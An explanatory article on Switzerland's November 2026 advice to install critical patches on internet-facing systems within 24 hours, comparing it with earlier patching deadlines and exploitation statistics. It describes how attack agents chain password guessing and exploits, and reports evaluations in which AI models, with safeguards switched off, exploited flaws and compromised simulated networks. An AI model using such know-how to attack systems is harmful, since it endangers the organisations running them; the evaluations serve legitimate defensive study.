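# Switzerland's 24-hour patching recommendation of November 2026

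## Security patches, patching deadlines and the Swiss cyber agency

In its advisory *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (Swiss NCSC) recommended that companies install critical security updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. The advice drew notice because organizations had long been used to having weeks to install such updates, and because the agency published it together with the first confirmed cases of attackers using AI agents against Swiss organizations.

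A security update, or patch, is software that removes a vulnerability. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. There are several steps between finding a flaw and patching the last server, and the argument over deadlines is mostly about how long each step takes.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Java4Shell, a flaw in the programming platform Java, became public a week before the Swiss advisory. The faulty code had shipped since January 2023, according to the timeline in *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026), a dashboard from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic across the internet. Researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaw with the help of AI, Otto (2026) reported in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*. The flaw is in a routine that decodes Base64, a way of writing any data as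 plain characters. Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, traced it to a counter with no lower limit. A specially built input of more than 128 bytes pushes the counter below zero, and the routine then writes about 62 bytes past the end of the memory reserved for the result. With a fair amount of further work, an attacker can use this to take control of the server.

Researchers who find such a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maker and keep it secret until a patch is ready, which is called an embargo. Java4Shell was under embargo, but word of its existence leaked early. A reported flaw also gets a CVE number, which identifies it unambiguously in a public register. Java4Shell's is CVE-2026-114938.

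A flaw then gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Oracle, which maintains Java's best-known edition, gave this flaw 8.1 (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of 'Java4Shell,' an AI-found Java bug*). In CVSS version 3.1, which Oracle's (2026) patch notices use, that score is "high", and the top grade, "critical", begins at 9.0. Condon noted that the same flaw counts as critical under the newer version 4. The Swiss agency also used the word "critical" in a notice of 18 November, listed in the Swiss NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), and told operators to check and update their systems immediately. Whether a deadline for "critical" flaws covers Java4Shell therefore depends on whose grade is used.

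Oracle releases its patches on the third Tuesday of each month. In November that was the 17th, and the fixed versions of Java came out at 21:00 UTC. Thirteen minutes later, according to GreyNoise's timeline, Calif published a write-up with the cause of the flaw and the input that triggers it. Even without a write-up, anyone can compare the old software with the new to see what the maker changed, so defenders and attackers start work at about the same time.

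Attackers next need an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Researchers at Calif used exploits to take over Jira, a program for tracking projects, and Keycloak, a program that manages logins, without a password, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). They did not share those exploits. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that several security companies had nonetheless seen probing and attempted attacks by 19 November, with no confirmed success.

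The next stage is mass attack, which begins when an exploit works unchanged on many machines, so that an attacker can run it against one internet address after another and break into those that are vulnerable. Internet-facing systems (those that strangers can reach over the internet, such as web servers and VPN gateways) are hit first, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organizations to give them priority. Java4Shell had not reached this stage by 30 November, when CrowdSec still saw no mass exploitation. This is probably because an attacker has to tailor the exploit to each application. A public exploit for one widely used product could quickly lead to mass attacks.

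A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists. Early in 2026 the software maker Ivanti released updates for two critical flaws in its product for managing company phones. Ivanti acknowledged in its notice, reproduced in CIRCL's *Recent bundles*, that attackers had already exploited the flaws at a very small number of customers. No patching deadline could have protected those customers, because the attacks came before the updates.

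The last step is installation, which is up to everyone who runs the software. Installing Java patches is awkward because many other products contain a copy of Java. Greig reported that CISA urged organizations to search their inventories for those bundled copies as well. Two days after Oracle's release, Cisco, Red Hat and other vendors were still working on fixes for their own products, so companies using those products could not patch them yet, whatever deadlines they had set themselves.

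It could still use a mitigation, which blocks the attack without fixing the flaw. For Java4Shell, GreyNoise listed a setting that switches off the faulty fast decoder. Fourteen hours after disclosure, CrowdSec offered a rule for detecting the attack in network traffic. Taking the system offline is also a mitigation, though a crude one.

### The three parts of a deadline

A patching deadline is the longest time allowed between a starting event and the installation of a patch. People quote the length, but it means little unless one also knows which flaws and systems the deadline covers and which event it is counted from. The Swiss recommendation covers critical flaws in internet-facing systems, and its 24 hours are counted from the release of the patch.

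A patching deadline can apply to flaws chosen by severity or by evidence of attacks. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once it knows that attackers are using it. The two approaches can lead to very different deadlines for the same flaw. The Stack's *CISA spots Oracle bug exploitation seven months after patch* describes a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10, which Oracle patched in January 2026. CISA listed it in late August and gave government security teams three days, whereas a three-day deadline counted from the patch would have ended in January.

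A very short deadline is conceivable only because it covers a restricted set of systems. A company may run thousands of computers but have only a few dozen that strangers can reach. Somebody has to know which ones those are, including any old test server that everyone has forgotten, since it is just as reachable as the main website.

Patching deadlines commonly start from one of three events: the release of the patch, the detection of the flaw on an organization's own network, or the listing of the flaw as exploited. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's patching rule specifies only "three days". The maker of the hospital's VPN gateway releases a patch at noon on Tuesday 2 March. The hospital's weekly Friday scan detects the unpatched gateway at noon on 5 March. Attackers start exploiting the flaw on a large scale on 12 March, and CISA adds it to the KEV catalog at noon on 16 March.

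| Event that starts the clock | Start | Three days end |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the patch | Tuesday 2 March | Friday 5 March |
| Detection on the hospital's network | Friday 5 March | Monday 8 March |
| Listing as exploited | Tuesday 16 March | Friday 19 March |

The dates are two weeks apart. If the rule means working days, the middle date moves again, to Wednesday 10 March. The hospital finishes patching before the mass attack begins under either of the first two clocks, but under the last it can follow its rule and still be exposed to attack for a week.

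CISA lists only flaws that attackers have exploited, so if the deadline starts at listing, a hospital doesn't have to interrupt its work for emergency patches to other flaws. If it starts at release, organizations have to hurry to patch every flaw in scope, including the many that nobody will exploit. The drawback of starting it at detection is that the deadline starts later for organizations that check for flaws less often.

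If the hospital shortened its rule to 24 hours from release, the deadline would be noon on Wednesday 3 March. That is two days before the weekly scan, so the hospital would miss the deadline without knowing about it.

"Release" can mean more than one date. Oracle released its Java patch on 17 November, but anyone using another company's product that contains Java must wait for that company's own release, which may come days later. If a rule doesn't specify which date counts, people may argue about the deadline when they need to be patching.

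### AI agents and older scanners

Attackers and defenders have both automated their work for decades. The older tool is the scanner, which runs a fixed list of checks, such as whether a server answers on a certain port or which version of a program it runs, and reports the results. A person then decides what to try. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, so it can do the person's part as well. For example, it may try the standard password on a login page, fail, detect that the software behind the page is out of date, pick a tool that exploits that version, and use the access it gains to look for the next target. When a defence stops one method, the agent can switch to another known one. The Swiss NCSC calls agents built for such attacks "agentic offensive frameworks" and adds that security testers use them too.

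The weaknesses the agency names are default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws, which human intruders have always used. An agent, however, often needs only a fraction of the time a person would take to find a vulnerable system and exploit it. Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that by 2 December attackers had used agents against ten Swiss institutions but had got into three.

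AI also helps find flaws, as Calif's discovery of Java4Shell illustrates. The Swiss NCSC had noted on 1 May, in *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), that advanced models help researchers identify flaws quickly and that criminals can misuse them to develop malware. Faster discovery means more patches to install, when there is already less time to install them.

### What the Swiss NCSC can order and what it can only advise

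The Swiss NCSC (Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit, or BACS, in German) is the federal government's centre of expertise for cybersecurity. It belongs to the defence department (Swiss NCSC, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026, title page). It coordinates the national cyberstrategy, runs a technical response team, and takes incident reports from companies and the public. In the first half of 2026 it received 27,128 voluntary reports, plus 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure.

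The agency's powers come from the Information Security Act (*Bundesgesetz über die Informationssicherheit*), which the Swiss parliament, the Bundesversammlung, passed in 2020. Under Article 73a, the agency analyses threats, warns the public and those at risk, and publishes recommendations for preventing attacks and responding to them. The advice of 24 November is one such recommendation. The agency also offers operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, free technical information and detection tools, which they can choose whether to use. It may examine an operator's systems to analyse an incident, but only if the operator agrees. None of these provisions lets the agency make a company install a patch.

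The agency can be firmer with software makers. When it learns of a flaw, it informs the maker and sets a deadline for fixing it, normally 90 days under the Bundesrat's *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (Cybersecurity Ordinance, 2025). It can shorten the deadline if the flaw threatens critical infrastructure, affects widespread systems, is especially easy to exploit, or is already being exploited. It can extend the deadline if the flaw is unusually laborious to fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the agency may publish information about the flaw, and the maker risks sanctions under public procurement law. Swiss law therefore provides a deadline for writing a patch, but there is only advice on how soon to install it.

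The recommendation is easy to confuse with the one binding 24-hour deadline for operators of critical infrastructure. Since 1 April 2025, they have had to report serious cyberattacks to the Swiss NCSC within 24 hours of discovering them. The duty covers attacks that endanger an operator's functioning, leak or manipulate information, stay hidden for a long time, or involve blackmail or threats. Many kinds of organisations must report, from universities and banks to airports and cloud providers, but many smaller ones are exempt.

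An organization that fails to report a cyberattack can be fined up to 100,000 Swiss francs, but only after it has missed two further deadlines, according to Mondaq's *Update to the new Information Security Act*. The government delayed the legal basis for fines until 1 October 2025 to give operators time to adjust, as Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council adopted cyberattack reporting obligation* records. An operator that patches three weeks late and suffers a break-in still fully meets the reporting duty if it reports the break-in the same day.

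Under the Information Security Act, a private company can't be penalized for patching late, but other rules may apply. The Bundesrat's ordinance refers to protection levels that certain electricity companies must meet under a separate ordinance for their sector, and a company that neglects patches could breach rules like these. Data protection law and contracts with customers can also include security requirements. In all these cases, the late patch would count as evidence of poor security in general. The Swiss NCSC's 24-hour recommendation would not be binding, but it might serve as a yardstick in such a dispute.

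By contrast, the Bundesversammlung requires federal bodies to protect their systems against misuse, assess their risks continuously and reduce those risks to a tolerable level. The act sets no number of days for installing a patch and lets each authority decide the consequences of breaking the rules. A separate ordinance governs security inside the administration, while the Cybersecurity Ordinance mainly covers the agency's dealings with everyone outside it, according to the Swiss federal government's notes on the Cybersecurity Ordinance. The federal unit for information security advises the authorities on carrying out the act. Federal auditors criticized unclear processes and gaps in the exchange of information between this unit and the agency, according to Netzwoche's *Neue Cyberaufsicht kämpft mit Anlaufschwierigkeiten* (2026).

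On 25 September 2026 the government ordered a draft of a new Cybersecurity Act that would set security rules for digital products, strengthen the protection of especially important data and require hosting and cloud providers to take security measures, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat erteilt Auftrag für neues Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026) reported. The defence department has until June 2027 to write the draft, which then goes to public consultation and both chambers of parliament.

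## Patching deadlines before 2026

In 2015, US federal agencies had 30 days to fix the worst flaws on their public servers, and shops that took card payments had a month. By the end of 2023, Australia was asking for fixes within 48 hours. Over the same years, governments also rethought which flaws needed a deadline, which systems it should cover and when it should start.

### Why deadlines ran to weeks

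Patches sometimes break things. A hospital that updates its patient records system on a Friday without testing may find on Monday that doctors can't log in. Careful administrators therefore install a patch on a few test machines, watch for problems, and roll it out to the rest at night or over a weekend, which easily takes a week or two. Under *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the KEV catalog, CISA removes a flaw from the catalog if the vendor's update causes a significant unforeseen problem that is worse than the flaw, and puts it back once the vendor has fixed the update.

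Patch release schedules favored a deadline of about a month. Microsoft has released most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month since 2003, and many IT departments built their routines around that date. They had about a month to test and install one batch before the next arrived.

Many people also believed that attackers needed time, because few could quickly study a patch, work out what it fixed and write a reliable exploit. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Patching applications and operating systems* (2025) warns organizations to expect exploit code within 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, and notes that attackers have sometimes written it within hours. *E8*, a web page that appears to repeat older guidance from the same agency, adds that for the most dangerous flaws, the protection a patch gives often far outweighs the small chance of having to undo it. The agency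 still allowed two weeks to patch internet-facing flaws that had no known exploit. That makes sense only if most flaws never get an exploit, and American figures from 2021 suggest that most don't.

The US directives do not explain how their deadlines were chosen. The 2015 directive said that critical flaws on public servers "should be immediately addressed", but allowed 30 days to fix them.

### Payment cards and Cyber Essentials

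One of the oldest patching deadlines comes from the payment industry. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires businesses that store, process or transmit card data to install critical patches within one month of release. The deadline covers every system that handles card data or could affect its security, whether or not the system is exposed to the internet. Card companies and banks impose the standard by contract, not by law, and a business that ignores it risks penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

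The standard has each business rank flaws by its own documented method, so two shops can set different deadlines for the same patch. Version 4.0, published in 2022, extended the one-month limit for critical flaws to high-severity flaws as well. Version 4.0.1 restricted it to critical flaws again in June 2024.

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. A certified organization must install an update within 14 days of its release if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high risk, or if the flaw has a CVSS version 3 score of 7 or more. The same deadline applies if the vendor doesn't give a severity. The rule covers laptops and office software as well as public servers. Cyber Essentials is voluntary, but suppliers need the certificate for some government contracts. In 2025 the rule was widened from patches to "vulnerability fixes", which also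 include changes of settings and scripts recommended by the vendor.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC) went further in its 2024 vulnerability management guidance, which recommended installing updates within five days on internet-facing systems, seven days for other operating systems and applications, and 14 days on internal or isolated systems. These are recommendations, and an organization can miss the five-day deadline by more than a week and still keep its Cyber Essentials certificate.

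### The American directives of 2015 and 2019

A binding operational directive (BOD) is an order that civilian agencies of the US executive branch must obey. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues these directives under a 2014 law on federal information security, and CISA, a DHS agency, now administers them. They do not apply to private companies, national security systems, or certain systems of the military and intelligence agencies.

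DHS issued its first deadline for critical flaws on 21 May 2015. The order, archived as CISA's *BOD 15-01*, covered flaws with the maximum CVSS score of 10 on internet-facing systems. DHS was already scanning those systems from outside and sending each agency a weekly "Cyber Hygiene report". The order gave agencies 30 days from the report to fix the critical flaws listed in it. An agency that needed longer had to tell DHS what was preventing the fixes, what it planned to do and when it would finish.

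The scanner that started the clock also checked the result. Repaired flaws dropped out of later reports, so it was hard for an agency to claim a fix it hadn't made. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the five directives in force in December 2018 and studied a random sample of 12 agencies in depth. It found that agencies did not always meet the 30-day deadline, but cited the directive that set it as an example of one that had strengthened federal security. GAO also criticized DHS for checking agencies' work under some directives and not others.

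CISA replaced the order four years later with a directive dated 29 April 2019 (CISA, 2019). The directive, *BOD 19-02*, gave agencies 15 calendar days to fix critical flaws and 30 to fix flaws of high severity. A flaw with a score of 8, for example, had no federal deadline under the old order. CISA said it made the change because agencies had become much better at fixing critical flaws within 30 days, and because government and industry reports indicated that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after their discovery.

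The 2019 directive also counted the deadline from an earlier date, when CISA's scanner first detected the flaw rather than when the agency received the weekly report. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 1 June for a flaw with a severity score of 10. The scanner finds the unpatched server on 4 June, and the agency receives the weekly report on 8 June. The 2015 order gives the agency until 8 July, 30 days after the report. The 2019 directive gives it until 19 June, 15 days after detection, and four of those days pass before the report arrives. In June 2019 CISA shortened this delay by emailing agencies within 24 hours of detecting a critical or high-severity flaw.

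Counting patching deadlines from detection has a weakness when the scanner can't check every system. The directive covered any system with a public internet address or a public hostname, but CISA's scanner could check only fixed IPv4 addresses, not hostnames, changing addresses or the newer IPv6 addresses. If a server could be found only through one of those, the directive covered it but the scanner could never give it a detection date. The directive did not cover systems that staff reach through a VPN or anything deeper inside the network.

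An agency that missed the deadline received a partly completed form from CISA and had three working days to return it with its constraints, temporary mitigations and a completion date. If an agency was repeatedly late, CISA officials could contact its senior managers. Nextgov's *CISA Cuts Deadline For Patching Critical Weaknesses In Half* (2019) reported that CISA regarded 15 and 30 days as maximums and expected agencies to aim to patch faster. In *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems*, CISA also encouraged local governments and private owners of critical infrastructure to take a similar approach.

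### From severity to known exploitation

Both directives prioritized flaws by severity, which is a poor guide to which ones attackers will exploit. The CVSS base score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. Many critical flaws are so complicated, or need such special conditions, that only researchers in a laboratory have ever exploited them.

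CISA reported with its next directive that attackers had exploited less than 4% of all known flaws. The US national vulnerability database then listed more than 160,000 flaws, so fewer than about 6,400 had been exploited. An agency patching in order of severity would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was exploiting.

Patching by severity score would also miss some flaws that mattered. CISA's experts had seen attackers combine flaws rated high, medium or even low in some of the most damaging attacks. An intruder might use one modest flaw to get an ordinary user's access to a server and another to become its administrator, though neither would reach the top of a list sorted by score.

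On 3 November 2021, CISA issued BOD 22-01, which set up the KEV catalog (CISA, 2021). CISA adds a flaw to the catalog if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as a patch. A researcher's published working exploit isn't enough by itself. CISA gathers evidence from security companies, foreign partners, its own investigations and daily searches of public reports, and commits to updating the catalog within 24 hours of learning of exploitation.

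Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. The longer limit presumably gave them time to clear a backlog of old flaws. CISA could shorten either period if the danger was grave. The directive covered all software and hardware on federal information systems, including systems that contractors ran for an agency, so a flaw deep inside the network now had a deadline too. The older directive stayed in force, and if a flaw fell under both, the earlier deadline applied.

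The change made patching lists shorter and more relevant, but the deadline now began only after an attack. By CISA's figures, attackers had exploited half of the flaws in the 4% within two days of disclosure, so waiting two weeks after listing could easily leave a server exposed while attacks were under way. Evidence of attacks can also take a long time to surface, as with the Oracle flaw that CISA listed seven months after the patch. A cautious agency would have treated the severity deadline and the catalog as a minimum and patched its most exposed systems sooner.

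CISA granted no waivers. If an agency couldn't apply the remedy in time, it had to take the affected system off the network or isolate it. This was much stricter than the 2019 directive, which let an agency explain a delay and propose a later date. However, SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA strongly recommended the catalog to private businesses and local governments, which had no duty to use it.

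CISA (2026) announced BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026 to replace both directives, and ExecutiveGov confirms that it revokes them.

### Australia's 48 hours

Australia came closest to the later Swiss recommendation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes eight protective measures called the Essential Eight. They grew out of four measures the agency made mandatory for government in 2012, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, regularly updated since) sorts organizations into levels from zero to three. Level One protects against attackers who use widely available tools on any victim they can find, and Level Three against those who adapt their methods to a chosen target.

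In October 2021, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches* (2021) set out a deadline for patching internet-facing services of two weeks from a patch's release, or 48 hours if an exploit existed. Because attackers don't announce their exploits, an organization might not know that the 48-hour deadline applied.

ASD closed much of that gap on 27 November 2023 by extending the 48-hour deadline to any internet-facing flaw that the vendor rates as critical, whether or not an exploit is known (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). It made the change after assessing how long attackers took on average to exploit flaws. Its examples of critical flaws were those that let an attacker bypass the login and gain privileged access, or run code without any user action. The rule now applied at all three levels, so even an organization aiming for basic protection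 had to meet it. The deadline for other internet-facing flaws remained two weeks.

To counterbalance this, the agency said, it lengthened the deadline for patching operating systems on workstations and internal servers at Levels Two and Three from two weeks to a month. That seems right to me for staffing reasons, since the same few administrators usually patch both sets of systems.

 

An organization can meet the 48-hour deadline by applying a vendor's mitigation, such as a changed setting, and install the patch later. It may also make exceptions if it documents them, gets them approved and reviews them regularly. It must scan its internet-facing systems for missing patches at least daily. Where the threat is high, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends 48 hours for internal servers and workstations too, if the vendor rates the flaw as critical or a working exploit exists.

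The Essential Eight is advice for most companies, but it becomes compulsory when a government policy, a regulator or a contract requires it. The Australian government requires most of its own departments to reach Level Two. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22% of federal entities reached that level overall in 2025, up from 15% but below the 25% of 2023. ASD attributes the shortfall against 2023 to the stricter rules of November 2023. An entity has to satisfy all eight measures to reach the level, so these figures don't show how many met the 48-hour deadline, but they are a reason not to assume that organisations meet published deadlines.

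On 15 October 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched a successor, *ASD Essentials*, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial equipment and cloud services. The agency is maintaining both frameworks during the transition. On 17 November, a week before the Swiss advisory, ASD's *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent* told organizations to prepare for more frequent updates and less time to install them.

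### Swiss advice before November 2026

Swiss authorities had mostly asked for well-organized patching and left the pace to each organization. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply published a minimum standard for information and communication technology (ICT) in 2018 and revised it in 2023. Under the standard, which builds on a framework from the US standards institute NIST, a company scores itself from 0 to 4 on a long list of measures, including how it manages vulnerabilities. A good score means the company has a process and follows it. The standard sets no general patching deadline in hours or days.

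The minimum standard began as a recommendation, but the government made it binding on electricity companies in July 2024. The scores a company must reach depend on its protection level, and larger or more important companies need higher scores. An electricity company can therefore breach the rules through careless patching, even though they set no deadline for installing a patch.

The financial regulator FINMA requires banks to protect their systems against cyberattacks and look for vulnerabilities regularly. Its circular on operational risks, which took effect in January 2024, sets no fixed number of days for patching. FINMA's 24-hour deadline applies to the first report of a serious cyberattack. The Information Security Act also sets no fixed number of days for federal bodies to patch their systems.

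The Swiss NCSC was more direct when it knew that particular servers were at risk. In the early 2020s it repeatedly warned organizations that ran Microsoft Exchange mail servers with serious unpatched flaws, and it sent registered letters to some that had not reacted. The agency wanted them to patch at once, but by the time a letter arrived, the patch had usually been available for weeks or months, so a deadline counted from release would already have passed. The 24-hour recommendation is meant to apply earlier, when the owner still has a chance of patching before an attack.

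### The deadlines compared

These rules would have set very different deadlines for Java4Shell, the Java flaw of November 2026. It scored 8.1, so it would have had no deadline under the American order of 2015, which covered only flaws scoring 10. The 2019 directive would have allowed 30 days from detection. BOD 22-01 would have set a deadline, normally two weeks, only once CISA had reliable evidence of exploitation. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days from the release of the relevant vendor's update. Australia allows 48 hours for an internet-facing service if the exploits that Calif's researchers wrote and kept private count as "working exploits". If they don't, and the vendor doesn't rate the flaw as critical, it allows two weeks.

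| Rule | Flaws and systems covered | Clock starts | Time allowed | Force | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Critical flaws in payment-card systems | Release | One month | Contract | Added high-severity flaws in 2022, dropped them in 2024 |
| Cyber Essentials (2014) | Critical and high-severity flaws in all systems within the certificate's scope | Release | 14 days | Voluntary, but a condition of some government contracts | Widened in 2025 to fixes other than patches |
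| BOD 15-01 (2015) | Flaws scoring 10 on internet-facing federal systems | Weekly scan report | 30 days | Binding on US civilian agencies | Replaced in 2019 |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing federal systems | Detection | 15 days if critical, 30 if high | Binding on US civilian agencies | Revoked in 2026 |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Exploited flaws on all federal information systems | Listing in the KEV catalog | Two weeks, or six months for CVE numbers from before 2021 | Binding on US civilian agencies | Revoked in 2026 |
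| Essential Eight (November 2023 version) | Internet-facing systems | Release | 48 hours if critical or a working exploit exists, otherwise two weeks | Advice, unless a policy, regulator or contract requires it | Successor launched in October 2026 |
| UK NCSC guidance (2024) | Internet-facing systems | Release | Five days | Advice | See the British deadlines of 2026 |
| Swiss minimum ICT standard (2018) | Vulnerability management in general | None | No fixed number | Advice, but binding on electricity companies since 2024 | Revised in 2023 |

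## How fast flaws are exploited and how fast they are patched

Most governments that shortened their patching deadlines said they did so because attackers now exploit flaws sooner after disclosure. Several security companies measure this delay. Their averages range from about a month to less than zero because they include different flaws and start counting from different dates.

### Time to exploit

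Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch, or the publication of the flaw, to the first known attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has one of the longest data series on it. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Positive Technologies' summary of Mandiant's findings, *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025.

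The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. Suppose they start using one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out, and four others 3, 5, 7 and 10 days after theirs. The average is (−60 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 10) ÷ 5, or −7 days, but the median is 5 days. An organization that patches within 24 hours is ahead of the attackers on four of these five flaws, while one that takes 14 days is ahead on none. The average would also be −7 days if attackers started using all five flaws a week before their patches, but then the patching deadline would make no difference to the first victims.

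The fall from 63 days to −7 therefore has two causes. Attackers use newly patched flaws sooner, and they also use more flaws that have no patch yet. Only the first is a reason to patch faster, and the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* bases its figures on Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Companies tend to call in a firm like Mandiant after a serious intrusion, so the sample probably contains more spies and skilled criminals than an ordinary company would face. The report notes that some of these groups specialize in VPN gateways and routers, which usually can't run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers.

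A short deadline can't help the first victims of a zero-day, but it may help later ones. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft patched it in July 2025, and that three more exploited it after the patch. A company that patched on the first day was safe from the later groups, unless somebody had already broken in. Patching doesn't remove an intruder, and in Mandiant's 2025 cases intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days.

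VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, publishes a series that shows the spread of exploitation times as well as the average. For each flaw in its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is larger than CISA's, it compares the date of the CVE record with the earliest evidence of an attack. The table groups the counts in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First evidence of attack, counted from CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
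|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and later fell. The largest change in 2026 is in the second row, which counts flaws first exploited 1 to 31 days after publication. In half a year, attackers began exploiting almost as many of these flaws as in all of 2025. These are the flaws for which a patching deadline shorter than a month can make a difference. The row covers too long a period to show how many of them would be patched in time under a 24-hour deadline but not under a 14-day one.

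More than 60% of the flaws in the 2026 column showed no sign of attack until at least a month after publication. An organization that reliably patched everything within a month would have fixed all of these before the first known attack. For most exploited flaws, then, patching every affected system matters more than patching on the first day.

Both dates in VulnCheck's comparison are approximate. A software maker may release its patch some days before or after the CVE record appears. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex than the CVE date suggests (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*). The first evidence of an attack can also come long after the attack, so the true delays are probably shorter than those in the table.

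VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws from 2025 used in ransomware attacks were first discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. The number of such flaws was small, but faster patching would have come too late for many of the first victims.

Rapid7, another security company, measures the time until CISA lists a flaw in its KEV catalog. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. A few flaws with very long delays pull the mean far above the median. The measure includes the time CISA takes to gather evidence, so attacks began before the flaws were listed. It leaves out flaws that CISA never listed.

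All these series cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit. According to VulnCheck, the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the number of new CVE records, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The percentage fell because the number of disclosed flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones.

### What AI changed

Language models could write exploits for some published flaws by 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 known flaws. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when given the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without it. The other models they tried exploited none. The sample was small, but the gap between the two GPT-4 results suggested that publishing a flaw might soon be enough for people who couldn't write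 an attack themselves to get a working one.

Results in 2025 depended heavily on the set-up. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agent exploited 13%. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025), several agents worked together on 841 published flaws and reproduced 428 of them with a working exploit, at an average cost of $2.77 each. At that price, an attacker could afford to try every new flaw.

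The amount of public exploit code grew in 2025, but a lot of it was poor. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, and coverage was 16.5% higher than the year before. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of the year, so a public exploit was a weak sign that an attack would follow.

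The models of 2026 are far better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to the security company MindFort, the test consists of 20 high-severity flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to get its own code to run in real versions of Chrome. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the same model scored 39.0% on a new edition built from flaws of the previous three months. The lower figure is more relevant to patching deadlines, since defenders are racing attackers over new flaws, and older ones may have appeared in the model's training data. Still, an attacker who could automatically exploit four in ten recent browser flaws would have been exceptional a few years ago.

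Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all of Irregular's individual tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute went on to test whole attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one, a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ones with advice from the UK NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without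 human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking, and no security team was watching the network or trying to stop the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a mistake in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

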